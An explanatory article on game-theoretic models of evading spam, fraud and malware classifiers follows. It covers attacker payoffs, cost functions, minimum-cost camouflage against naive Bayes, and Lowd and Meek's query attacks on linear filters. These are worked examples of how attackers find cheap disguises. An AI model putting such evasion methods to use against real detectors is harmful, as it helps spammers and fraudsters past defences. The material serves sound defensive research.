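# How game models of classifier evasion specify the attacker's costs and gains

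## The players, the features and the payoffs

Spam filters, bank fraud monitors and malware scanners all classify incoming items as malicious or benign. People whose items are classified as malicious have a reason to study the classifier and change what they submit. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have described this contest with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game model predicts what an attacker will change, based on inputs the modeller supplies: what the attacker earns when an item gets through, what each change costs, and which changes the attacker cannot make.

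### What a detector does

A detector is a classifier that labels an email, file or other input malicious or benign. Software first reduces the input to a list of measured properties called features, such as whether a certain word occurs, how old the sending account is, or how many connections a program opens. The detector then uses these features to label the input, often by comparing their weighted sum with a threshold.

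According to its guide *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the open-source mail filter SpamAssassin checks a message against its rules, adds the scores of the rules that match, and declares the message spam if the sum reaches a required level, 5.0 by default. The guide includes an example of a spam message that scored only 1.3 points on a system whose administrator required 9. The rule that contributed most was a test for three exclamation marks in the subject line.

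Detectors make two kinds of error. A false negative is a malicious input that gets through, and a false positive is a benign input that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and the two are rarely equally harmful. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011) point out in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that handling legitimate mail correctly can be critical to an email provider's business, while a missed spam message mostly uses up processing and storage. The developers of SpamAssassin chose its default scores to produce roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages. That sort of target limits how strict a defender can be, which benefits attackers.

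### Evasion, and why test accuracy misleads

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a trained detector labels it benign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places evasion at the deployment stage, after training, when the attacker alters only the detector's input. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack called poisoning.

Engineers usually judge a detector by its test accuracy, the share of held-back labelled examples that it classifies correctly. Test accuracy predicts future performance well as long as future inputs resemble those examples, but an attacker who reacts to the detector deliberately sends inputs that differ from them.

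In *Adversarial Classification*, the first formal version of the game, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. The filter used naive Bayes, which learns from past mail how much more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up this evidence over the words of a new message. On untouched mail, at the mildest of three penalties for false positives, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages and flagged 2 legitimate ones, an accuracy of 96.7 percent. When a simulated spammer added words that are typical of legitimate mail, the filter missed all 481. Because most of the messages were legitimate, its accuracy was still 83.3 percent, just under what a filter that flagged nothing would have scored.

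The spammer in this experiment was an algorithm with access to the filter's exact weights. It received 20 units for each delivered message and paid 1 unit for each added word, so it could add up to twenty words without a loss. Dalvi and colleagues chose these figures themselves. When they allowed the spammer only to replace words with synonyms, at the same price per word, the filter missed about 410 messages. They also built a filter that accounted for the added words, and its misses fell back to 93, with no false positives. This second filter was given the spammer's true costs, which a real defender would not have.

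Test accuracy also falls when data changes over time for ordinary reasons, and there are established learning methods for tracking that change. Dalvi and colleagues note that those methods do not cover evasion, because the change depends on the classifier, and spammers would have altered their messages differently to evade a different filter. Retraining does not necessarily stop evasion either. In a repeated version of their simulation, the filter learned from the altered spam, so the spammer's favourite words stopped helping and the spammer dropped them. After its next round of learning, the filter again treated those words as signs of legitimate mail, and its performance kept swinging between two levels.

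### Two players and three specifications

The game has a defender, who chooses the detector, and an attacker, who chooses the inputs. Their names vary across the literature. For example, Dalvi and colleagues call them Classifier and Adversary, and Brückner and colleagues call them the learner and the data generator. Senders of ordinary mail usually make no choices in the game. Dalvi and colleagues rule out any change to benign inputs, and Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the "non-attacker" behave at random according to a distribution both players know.

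In research on strategic classification, anyone may game the classifier, including people who deserve the favourable label, so the designer cannot treat every change as an attack. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to select applicants, parents could buy books and leave them unread. These models define the cost of a change in the same way as models of spam filtering, and much of the theory about costs comes from research on strategic classification.

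For the attacker a modeller must specify three things.

The attacker's gain is what the attacker receives, before costs, if the input gets through. For a spammer it might be the expected income from a delivered advertisement, and for a card thief the value of the goods.

The cost function, written c(x, x'), gives the attacker's cost of changing input x into input x'. Some of that cost is money or labour, but much of it is the loss of the input's intended effect. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not edit a message so much that it no longer sells the product, and Hardt and colleagues treat removing a link to malware as costly because the message then loses its purpose.

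The modeller also has to specify what the attacker cannot change. In the word-adding experiment, the spammer could insert words but not delete any, to represent content the spammer was unwilling to give up. A modeller can write such a limit as a separate rule or give the forbidden changes infinite cost. Dalvi and colleagues do the latter in one theorem, where every change costs either one unit or infinity.

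Utility is the gain minus the cost, and minus any penalty for being caught if the model includes one. A player's best response is the action with the highest utility against a given action of the other player. For an attacker who faces a fixed detector f and stands to gain G, it is the x' that maximises

G · [f(x') = benign] − c(x, x'),

where the bracket equals 1 if the detector passes x' and 0 if it does not. (The formula leaves out penalties.) An attacker whose input already passes has nothing to do. Otherwise the attacker looks for the cheapest change that gets the input through, makes it if it costs less than G, and leaves the input alone if it does not. Authors generally assume that an attacker who would exactly break even stays put. Hardt and colleagues arrive at the rule "move if the cost is below 2", which looks arbitrary until one sees that they score rejection as −1 and acceptance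 as +1, so that acceptance is worth 2. Only the size of the costs relative to the gain matters. Doubling every cost and the gain together leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

### Who moves first

A model also needs an order of moves. In one common version, the players choose without seeing each other's choice, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of actions from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a detector first, and the attacker observes it and plays a best response. The defender anticipates that response, so it ranks detectors by how they perform after evasion and may prefer one that does worse on current mail.

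Which version of the game fits depends on what the attacker can find out. Brückner and colleagues call full disclosure a pessimistic assumption, since neither email providers nor credit card companies publish a complete account of their security measures. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) make the opposite case in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. They point out that spammers experiment with filters, and argue that a defender whose model the attacker can probe may be unwise to play the Nash equilibrium. NIST also classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, black-box attackers have little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and see the results, and grey-box attackers fall in between. SpamAssassin is close to white-box because anyone can download its default scores, although each site can change them and train part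 of the filter on its own mail.

Some models don't fit neatly under one heading. Dalvi and colleagues give each player a single move, and their spammer assumes the filter is unaware of any opponent. Dritsoula and colleagues object that this yields best responses but no equilibrium. The order of moves can also matter less than one would expect. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) adopts the Nash version because an attacker may lack perfect information about the defender's strategy, but in the game it analyses, the defender guards against the worst case under either order. In both versions the attacker plays a best response, which the modeller computes from the attacker's gain and costs, so a mistake in those figures does harm regardless of who moves first.

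### A filter with three features

A small invented example makes the pieces concrete. A filter checks three features of each message and records 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent:

- a: the message contains a suspicious link
- b: it contains a price word
- c: the subject line is in capitals

The filter flags the message if 3a + 2b + c is at least 4. SpamAssassin uses the same method with hundreds of rules instead of three.

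A spammer has a message with all three features, which scores 6. Delivery earns the spammer $5, and a flagged message earns nothing and brings no further penalty. Removing the link costs $4, because the link leads readers to the shop. Removing the price word and putting the subject line in ordinary type each cost $1. The spammer can change nothing else.

| Features removed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
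| none | 6 | flagged |
| capitals (c) | 5 | flagged |
| price word (b) | 4 | flagged |
| price word and capitals (b, c) | 3 | delivered |
| link (a) | 3 | delivered |
| link and capitals (a, c) | 2 | delivered |
| link and price word (a, b) | 1 | delivered |
| all three | 0 | delivered |

Five of the eight versions get through, but only two are minimal, meaning that putting back any removed feature would get the message flagged again. One removes only the link, and the other removes the price word and the capitals. The other three delivered versions remove the link and unnecessarily remove at least one other feature.

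The defender could catch both minimal versions by lowering the threshold to 3. But the filter would then also flag every legitimate message with a suspicious link, and every shop newsletter that combines a price word with a subject line in capitals. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much such mail there is and how much harm each false positive does.

Removing the link leaves the spammer $1 of the $5. Making the two small edits instead leaves $3 if their $1 losses add up, which is an assumption about the cost function. A message with neither a price nor a loud subject line might lose the spammer far more than $2.

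Published models get their figures in much the same way, by stipulation or informed guess. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each player knows the other's parameters, but concede that this is unlikely in practice and hope that a rough guess will do. Hardt and colleagues used data on review spam from a Brazilian social network to build a cost function that roughly reflects the revenue a spammer loses by changing each attribute. They acknowledge that no such function can be perfectly realistic, but report that their classifier still beat a standard one when they introduced sizeable errors into the model. In contrast, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) prove in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that for a broad class of cost functions, even a small error in the assumed cost can, in the worst case, leave a classifier no better than guessing.

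A wrong estimate of the spammer's costs could weaken the small filter. Suppose the spammer can replace the suspicious link with a clean one for $1, but the defender believes it costs $4. The defender expects the spammer to clean up the wording instead. The spammer changes the link and leaves the wording alone, so the filter can no longer use its most heavily weighted feature.

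## What the attacker gains, and why the game is rarely zero-sum

In the three-feature example, the spammer earned $5 for a delivered message and nothing for a flagged one, but the example assigned no value to the defender's losses. Published models usually need payoffs for both players, and they differ in when the attacker gets paid, what detection costs, and whether the defender loses what the attacker gains.

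### The payoff table of 2004

Dalvi and colleagues give each player a payoff for every combination of a message's label and its true class. They write the attacker's payoffs as U_A(label, true class), with + for malicious and − for benign. So U_A(−,+) is the payoff from a malicious message that the filter labels benign, and U_A(+,+) is the payoff from one that the filter catches. The defender has a matching table, U_C. Their spam experiments used these values:

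| True class | Filter's label | Attacker, U_A | Defender, U_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| malicious | benign | 20 | −1 |
| malicious | malicious | 0 | 1 |
| benign | malicious | 0 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |
| benign | benign | 0 | 1 |

In the general definition U_A(+,+) is negative, which allows for a penalty when the filter catches a message. The experiments set it to zero.

The attacker's gain from a successful disguise is

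ΔU_A = U_A(−,+) − U_A(+,+),

which comes to 20 in the experiments. ΔU_A plays the part of the gain G in the best-response formula, so the attacker disguises a message only if the cheapest disguise costs less than ΔU_A.

ΔU_A is a difference, so a penalty for detection increases it. Suppose the spammer with the $5 message also loses $2, perhaps the price of a new sending account, each time the filter flags a message. ΔU_A then rises from $5 to $7. If the cheapest disguise costs $6, the spammer loses $2 by sending the message unaltered and $1 by disguising it, so the rule predicts a disguise. A real spammer would presumably not send the message at all, but the attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' model can only alter a malicious message or send it unchanged. If the spammer could withhold the message, they would pay no more than $5 for a disguise, with or without the penalty. The penalty would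 then matter only to a spammer who was unsure whether the disguise would work.

Dalvi and colleagues also ask whether the game has a Nash equilibrium. Their Theorem 2.1 covers the narrow case where changing one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible. In that case an equilibrium always exists, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. They omit the proof for lack of space. This cost model removes most of the trade-off between cost and gain, because if ΔU_A is more than one unit, every possible change that evades the classifier is worth making.

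The theorem is also hard to use. Three yes-or-no features allow 8 possible messages and 256 possible detectors, while ten features allow 1,024 messages and a number of detectors that has 309 digits. Finding the equilibrium also requires the exact probability of every message, which neither player would have. Dalvi and colleagues therefore leave the general case open and study play in turns. They still assume that the players know each other's payoffs, which they admit is unlikely, and they leave strategies that tolerate imprecise knowledge to future work.

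### Rewards that survive detection

A spam filter acts before the message earns anything. Other detectors are slower. A malicious app may sit in an online store for weeks, showing advertisements and collecting personal data, before the store removes it. For cases like this, Dritsoula and colleagues let the attacker keep the reward whatever happens and charge a separate cost for detection:

U_A(v, f) = R(v) − c_d · [f(v) = malicious]

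Here v is the set of feature values the attacker chooses, f is the detector, R(v) is the reward, and c_d is the cost of detection, which they interpret as the future income a detected attacker loses. The formula has no separate term for the effort of changing features. Instead, a milder attack has a lower R(v). They say the model does not fit spam, because the user never sees a flagged email and the spammer earns nothing from it.

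The defender in this game has to randomise. Against a fixed detector, the attacker would pick the most rewarding attack that still passes, and the defender would then want a different detector. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only detectors that flag everything whose reward to an attacker would reach a threshold t, with t drawn at random. If there are N possible attacks, this cuts the number of detectors to consider from 2^N to N + 1.

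The probabilities follow from the fact that a player who randomises must be indifferent between the options. Take two attacks that the attacker uses and that earn r₁ and r₂, with r₂ the larger. The attacker is indifferent only if the extra reward exactly offsets the extra risk:

π(r₂) − π(r₁) = (r₂ − r₁) / c_d,

where π is the probability of detection. If detection costs $100, an attack that earns $10 more must face a detection probability 10 percentage points higher.

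The defender must be indifferent too. Let p be the chance that a given user is an attacker, c_fa the cost of a false alarm, and P_N(v) the share of ordinary users who show the feature values v. Flagging v gains the defender c_d whenever an attacker chose it and loses c_fa whenever an ordinary user did. The two balance when the attacker chooses v with probability

((1 − p) / p) · (c_fa / c_d) · P_N(v).

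So the attacker copies the behaviour of ordinary users, but only among the most rewarding actions.

This detector ranks inputs by their value to an attacker, whereas standard detectors score them by their resemblance to past attacks. The defender therefore needs R(v) for every input it might see, which may be harder to get than a set of labelled examples. The result also depends on c_d being the same for every attack. Dritsoula and colleagues mention tax audits as an exception, since the fine usually depends on the amount misreported. They believe the analysis could cover such cases, but leave that for later work.

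### Gains that shrink as the item changes

Changing an item can also make it less valuable. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, describe malware that sends spam from other people's computers. Its author can escape a detector that counts outgoing messages by sending almost none, but then the malware earns almost nothing. They write the gain from an item that passes as

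g = max(k − a·|x' − x|, 0),

where k is the gain from an unaltered item, |x' − x| is the size of the change, and a is the gain lost per unit of change. Flagged items earn nothing.

In the 2004 payoffs, Dalvi's spammer bears the cost of added words even if the filter still catches the message. Here the only cost is the lower value of an item that gets through, so a failed disguise has no cost. That seems right for a watered-down sales pitch but wrong for a tool or account that the spammer has to buy. The floor at zero also matters, because without it an attacker can do worse by getting a heavily altered item through than by having it flagged. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, a shorter paper by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton on the same model, omits the floor.

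To test the effect of a, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues simulated a detector with a single feature. Legitimate items averaged 5 and malicious items averaged 1, with little overlap. The attacker could multiply all the malicious values by some factor, and the defender then refitted the detector. With no alteration and equal costs for the two kinds of error, the detector mislabelled 0.22 percent of items. As a rose from 0 to 0.7, the attacker's best factor moved towards 1, which means no alteration. The attacker's gain was close to zero at a = 0.2, and the detector's error fell sharply beyond that.

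An unaltered item gained the attacker k = 1, and the two averages were 4 units apart. At a = 0.2, an item that moves the whole distance keeps a fifth of its value. At a = 0.7, it is worthless after moving about 1.4 units, well short of the legitimate average. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues conclude that the penalty must pass a threshold before the attacker gives up, and that raising it much further achieves little. They add that finding this threshold for a real feature is still difficult.

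The loss need not be proportional to the change. Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu (2018), in *Adversarial Clustering*, compare three formulas for the attacker's gain, where d is the distance the attacker moves an item:

- logarithmic: max(k − a·log(d + 1), 0)
- linear: max(k − a·d, 0)
- exponential: max(k − e^(a·d), 0)

The table uses the values of a from their one-attacker simulations (4, 1.5 and 0.75) and an item with k = 10, chosen here for illustration.

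| Distance moved | Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Wei and colleagues describe the three penalties as increasingly severe. With these values, that is true only for large changes, and the logarithmic penalty is the largest for small ones. The exponential penalty is one unit even for an item that has not moved, because e^0 is 1.

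In the simulations, the defender drew a boundary around the centre of the normal items, and the attacker moved malicious items some fraction of the way towards that centre. When the defender moved first, the attacker went 78 percent of the way under the logarithmic penalty, 72 percent under the linear one and 63 percent under the exponential one. When the defender moved second, the figures were 20, 39 and 23 percent respectively. The order of moves made more difference than the penalty formula. The simulations do not isolate the formula's effect, because the parameter a changed along with it.

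### Costs paid once and costs paid per attempt

None of these models separates the cost of setting up an attack from the cost of repeating it. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, do so, by defining each player's utility as

total reward − initial costs − ongoing costs.

An attacker's initial costs might include studying the target, stealing or imitating its model, and buying hardware. Ongoing costs grow with the number of attempts, and include computing time and any fee the target charges per prediction. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, earns R₊ when it succeeds, loses R₋ when it fails and costs O to make, its expected payoff is

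s·R₊ − (1 − s)·R₋ − O.

This is positive when

s > (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋).

A spammer who earns $5 per success, pays 50 cents per attempt and loses $1 per failure breaks even when 25 percent of attempts succeed (1.5/6). Without the $1 penalty, the break-even rate is 10 percent.

Samsinger and colleagues leave initial costs out of this condition because they assume that the attacker has already paid them, even if no attack follows. They acknowledge that this assumption is debatable, and initial costs do matter to someone who is still deciding whether to start. With a 50 percent success rate, the spammer above makes $1.50 per attempt on average, so a set-up that costs $3,000 pays for itself after 2,000 attempts. A spammer who expects to make only 500 attempts would not start, although each attempt would be profitable on average.

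Samsinger and colleagues argue that the break-even rate, the chance of success at which an attack becomes worthwhile, is close to zero in practice, because the law rarely punishes such attacks and the rewards are much larger than the running costs. A rational attacker with any chance of success therefore always attacks. They state this as a judgement, without measuring it. The defender can try to raise the break-even rate by making attempts more expensive, reducing the reward, or increasing the penalty for failure.

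Their advice to defenders is less obvious. Known methods of hardening a classifier against evasion reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let Δacc be the accuracy lost on untouched inputs and Δrob the accuracy gained on attacked ones. If the attacker can alter a share r of all inputs, hardening gains r·Δrob and loses (1 − r)·Δacc. If the two models cost the same to run, hardening is therefore not worthwhile when

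r ≤ Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob).

Samsinger and colleagues applied the formula to published results for classifiers of small photographs. In one case, hardening reduced accuracy on untouched images from 95.2 to 87.3 percent, and the defender was better off without it unless attackers could alter more than about 17 percent of the inputs. In another, the threshold was about 10 percent. They suggest that the realistic share of altered inputs may be as low as 1 percent.

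The rule treats every error as equally harmful, an assumption they list as open to dispute. If a missed attack harms the defender m times as much as an error on an untouched input, the break-even share becomes Δacc / (Δacc + m·Δrob). If accuracy falls by 8 percentage points on untouched inputs and rises by 40 on attacked ones, the break-even share is 17 percent when both errors are equally harmful. It falls to 1 percent if a missed attack is twenty times as harmful, the ratio Wei and colleagues use in their simulations. It rises to 67 percent if an error on an untouched input is ten times as harmful as a missed attack, as might be true for email. The defender's payoffs therefore matter as much here as the number of attackers.

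### Why the payoffs rarely add up to zero

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Evasion resembles such a game because the attacker wants the malicious input to pass and the defender wants to stop it, but each player also has costs that are not gains for the other. For example, the spammer with the $5 message might pay $2 to disguise it, while the defender might lose $1 for each delivered spam message and $20 for each legitimate message the filter flags.

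| Outcome | Spammer | Defender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam passes, unaltered | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| spam passes after $2 of edits | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| spam flagged, unaltered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| spam flagged after $2 of edits | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| legitimate message passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| legitimate message flagged | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The defender loses $20 when the filter flags a newsletter, but the spammer gains nothing. If the spammer spends $2 on edits, none of that money goes to the defender.

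A modeller could make this game zero-sum in two ways, but each gives one player the wrong incentives. If the defender's payoff is the negative of the spammer's, the defender loses nothing from false positives and might as well flag everything. If the spammer's payoff is the negative of the defender's, the spammer earns $20 whenever the filter blocks a legitimate message, which would suit a saboteur but not a spammer who wants to sell something. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues treat the zero-sum game as a special case of their model, equivalent to preparing for the worst possible attacker. They consider that too pessimistic in some settings, such as online lending, where faking a good application is expensive.

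A higher cost for false positives helps the attacker indirectly, because the defender then lets more malicious items through. In Kantarcioglu and colleagues' six-feature simulation in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, an attacker who altered nothing earned 0.19 per malicious item, out of a possible 1, when flagging a good item cost the same as missing a bad one, and 0.61 when it cost ten times as much.

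Some models are nevertheless constant-sum, meaning that the payoffs always add up to the same number. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) defines the detector's payoff as the probability that it catches a malicious input and the attacker's payoff as the probability that the detector misses it, so the two add up to 1. The paper treats the other costs as limits. The detector must label at least a set share of benign inputs correctly, and the attacker's average squared change must stay below a set amount.

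This keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out a good deal. Changes within the limit are free, so the attacker never decides that a disguise is too expensive. False positives within the limit are also free. All malicious inputs are equally valuable, and the payoffs don't allow for an attacker who gives up because the income no longer covers the effort.

Whether the payoffs add up to zero also depends on the units. If the spammer's column were in cents, the sums in the table would change, but neither player would do anything differently. Each player compares only their own payoffs, and multiplying all of them by the same positive number or adding a constant to them preserves every comparison, including comparisons between gambles. Dritsoula and colleagues divide the defender's payoff by p to simplify their formulas. In Farokhi's game, subtracting one half from each payoff makes the total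 zero.

If the players move at the same time, the modeller can also add to one player's payoff any amount that depends only on the other player's choice, without changing the equilibria. For example, the spammer cannot influence how many newsletters the filter flags, so adding the defender's losses from false positives to the spammer's payoff would not affect the spammer's decisions. Dritsoula and colleagues use this to show that their game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. The defender's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does, provided the model has the payoffs right.

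The same steps work for the spam table. Dividing the spammer's payoffs by 5 makes a delivered message worth 1 to the spammer, the same amount the defender loses. Crediting the spammer with the defender's false-positive losses, and the defender with the spammer's rescaled editing costs, then makes the two payoffs exact opposites. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, even though the payoff sums in the table range from 4 to −20.

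A spam-filtering game can sometimes be converted into a zero-sum game by rescaling the payoffs and crediting the defender with what the spammer spends on edits. This doesn't work if the defender moves first, because the choice of filter then affects that spending. The defender would have a reason to choose filters that provoke expensive edits, even if they stop no more spam. The conversion also requires the attacker's gain from a delivered item to always be the same multiple of the defender's loss. That condition fails if some items are far more lucrative than others but no more harmful. It also fails in the model of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, where an altered item earns the attacker less but harms the defender as much as an unaltered one.

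## Costs added up feature by feature

The simplest way to price a disguise is to price each feature change separately and add up the prices. Dalvi and colleagues write W_i(x_i, x_i') for the cost of changing feature i from the value x_i to the value x_i', and define the cost of turning input x into x' as

W(x, x') = Σ_i W_i(x_i, x_i').

An additive cost function sums the costs of the individual changes, and leaving a feature alone costs nothing. In the three-feature filter example, changing the price word costs the spammer $1, changing the capitals costs $1, and changing both costs $2. This leaves the modeller far fewer costs to specify. Thirty yes-or-no features allow about a billion inputs and a billion billion pairs of inputs, but an additive cost function needs only sixty costs, one for changing each feature in each direction.

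### The cheapest disguise against naive Bayes

A naive Bayes filter measures the evidence from each feature value as log-odds,

LO(x_i) = log [P(x_i | malicious) / P(x_i | benign)],

which is positive if the value is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The score of the whole message is

LO(x) = log [P(malicious) / P(benign)] + Σ_i LO(x_i).

The filter flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold, which depends on the defender's payoffs:

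LT = log [(U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)) / (U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+))].

With the payoffs from the spam experiments and the mildest penalty for false positives, the fraction is 11/2, so the filter flags a message only if it estimates that the message is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. At the harshest penalty, the fraction is 500.5.

The attacker has to close the gap between the score and the threshold, gap(x) = LO(x) − LT. Changing feature i to x_i' lowers the score by ΔLO(i, x_i') = LO(x_i) − LO(x_i'). Dalvi and colleagues call the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap the minimum cost camouflage, and write the search for it as an integer program. A variable δ(i, x_i') equals 1 if the attacker makes that change and 0 if not:

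minimise Σ W_i(x_i, x_i') · δ(i, x_i')
subject to Σ ΔLO(i, x_i') · δ(i, x_i') ≥ gap(x),

with at most one new value per feature. The attacker goes ahead only if the total is less than ΔU_A, the gain from a successful disguise.

This closely resembles the knapsack problem, in which a hiker picks the most valuable items that stay within a weight limit. The attacker instead needs a minimum amount of value (log-odds) for the least weight (cost). Dalvi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Starting with the changes that gain the most log-odds per dollar can cost more than necessary. Suppose that removing the link from the three-feature message cost $1.80 instead of $4. The price word gives the most per dollar, at 2 points for $1, and the link comes next. A spammer who made the changes in that order would pay $2.80, although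 removing the link alone is enough.

The difficulty mostly disappears if the attacker rounds the log-odds to whole units. Let F(i, w) be the least cost of lowering the score by at least w units using only the first i features. Then

F(i, w) = min over x_i' of [W_i(x_i, x_i') + F(i − 1, w − ΔLO(i, x_i'))],

where the options include leaving feature i as it is. F is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if units remain but no features do. This method, called dynamic programming, solves each small problem once and reuses the answer. Its running time grows with the size of the gap in units multiplied by the number of possible feature values, so finer rounding gives a more exact answer but takes longer.

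The three-feature filter has points in place of log-odds. The message scores 6 and gets through at 3 or less, so the spammer must remove 3 points. At the original dollar prices the calculation looks like this:

| Features the spammer may remove | Cost of losing 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| capitals | $1 | impossible | impossible |
| capitals, price word | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| capitals, price word, link | $1 | $1 | $2 |

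Adding the link as an option changes nothing, because its 3 points cost $4 and the spammer can already get them for $2.

Often the attacker can skip the calculation. Let r be the largest reduction in log-odds that any single change buys per unit of cost. Closing the gap must then cost at least gap(x)/r, however the attacker combines the changes. If that already exceeds ΔU_A, the attacker leaves the message alone. This is Dalvi and colleagues' Lemma 4.1, which they write as

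max (ΔLO(i, x_i') / W_i(x_i, x_i')) < gap(x) / ΔU_A.

In the example, the best rate is 2 points per dollar, so losing 3 points costs at least $1.50. A spammer who earns less than that per delivered message will not try to evade the classifier. If the spammer earns $1.75, the lemma is inconclusive, and the full calculation is needed to show that the actual cost of $2 is still too high.

Additive costs also help the defender, who must consider every original that the spammer might have disguised as the message received. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if x' is the lowest-cost disguise for some original, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for any version of that original with only some of the changes made. The proof relies on the cost of all the changes being equal to the cost of some of them plus the cost of the rest. So if the small filter receives a message with a link but no price word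 or capitals, the original may have had both, only the price word, only the capitals, or neither. The defender can build this list from single changes instead of checking every possible message.

### The prices in the spam experiments

In Dalvi and colleagues' word-adding and synonym experiments, each word cost the spammer 1 unit. To represent a spammer who pays for each bit of mail sent, they also tried charging 0.1 units per added character, which allowed 200 extra characters.

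Setting the spammer's cost per added character instead of per added word barely helped the ordinary filter. At the mildest false-positive penalty, it missed 477 of the 481 spam messages instead of all of them. The filter that anticipated the spammer's changes missed 94, compared with 93 under the per-word cost. It did worse against synonyms, missing 164 and flagging one legitimate message, although the ordinary filter did better against synonyms than against added words.

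The choice of word costs affected the computation much more. If every added word costs the same, the spammer can add the most legitimate-looking words first, and computing this took less than 5 milliseconds per message. If the cost is per character, words differ in cost, so the spammer again has to solve a knapsack problem, which took about 500 milliseconds.

The experiments did not vary the gain, so they do not show at what cost per word the spammer would stop adding words.

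### Two price lists for one filter

A common shortcut is to give every change the same price, so that the cost of a disguise is the number of features changed. The three-feature filter shows how much that can matter. These are the five versions of the message that get through:

| Features removed | Number of changes | Dollar cost | Left from the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| link | 1 | $4 | $1 |
| price word and capitals | 2 | $2 | $3 |
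| link and capitals | 2 | $5 | $0 |
| link and price word | 2 | $5 | $0 |
| all three | 3 | $6 | −$1 |

For the same filter and message, a model that counts changes predicts that the spammer removes the link, while a model that uses the dollar prices predicts that the spammer keeps the link and removes the price word and the capitals. The two predicted messages have no features in common.

A defender who relied on the count would expect spam with a price word and capitals but no link. Raising the weight of the capitals from 1 to 2 would catch that spam, because the two features together would score 4, but it would also wrongly flag every shop newsletter that has both. The real spammer would still remove the price word and the capitals for $2, and the message would still get through because the remaining link scores only 3.

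### Finding a cheap disguise by trial and error

So far the attacker has known the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how well an attacker could do by submitting inputs and seeing only whether the filter labels them malicious or benign. Their cost function is

a(x) = Σ_i a_i · |x_i − x_i^a|,

where x^a is the input the attacker would ideally send, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and a_i is the price of moving feature i by one unit. This linear cost is a special case of the additive one. The price must be proportional to the size of the change, and the same upwards as downwards. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all inputs that the detector labels benign. For the three-feature message it is $2 at the dollar prices, or 1 if the spammer counts changes.

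Lowd and Meek give the attacker one input that the detector flags and one that it passes. For a linear detector, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, they prove results for two kinds of feature.

If the features are continuous, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost, for any ε above zero, under any linear cost function with positive prices. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker starts from the flagged input and changes its features one by one to match the passing input until the label switches. The last feature changed is one that affects the label. By moving that feature back and forth, the attacker finds an input very close to the threshold. Measuring how far each other feature must then move to switch the label gives the relative weights. The attacker then changes only the feature with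 the highest ratio of weight to price.

The attacker needs to change only the feature that lowers the score most per dollar, because a continuous feature can move as far as necessary. If the price word in the small filter were continuous, the score could take fractional values, and any score below 4 would pass. The spammer would then need to lose just over 2 points instead of 3, and could do so by lowering the price word's value from 1 to slightly below 0, for just over $1. A word that is either present or absent cannot go below 0, so the yes-or-no case needs different mathematics.

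With yes-or-no features, it can be hard even to tell whether a feature matters. A feature with a tiny weight makes a difference only if some combination of the others lands almost exactly on the threshold, and Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete. That result involves no cost function. Their positive result assumes that every change costs the same, which makes it much narrower than the one for continuous features. Under that assumption, the attacker can use polynomially many queries to find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum.

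The method starts from the passing input and repeatedly tries to undo a change or to replace two changes with one new one. It stops when neither produces an input that still passes. In the small example, the spammer might begin with a message that has none of the three features. Restoring the link gives a score of 3, which passes, but restoring either of the others as well gets the message flagged. The spammer then puts back the price word and the capitals and takes out the link. This message also scores 3, so the method accepts it and stops with one change, the missing link.

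This answer makes the fewest possible changes, but the swap has doubled its cost from $2 to $4. If the link had been worth $40, the swap would have made the disguise twenty times as expensive. The factor-of-two bound therefore depends on equal prices, and Lowd and Meek prove no comparable bound for yes-or-no features with unequal prices.

They also tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled by hand. Each word added or obfuscated cost 1 unit. The simulated spammer knew only a list of English words that the filter used, a small part of the filter's nearly 290,000 features.

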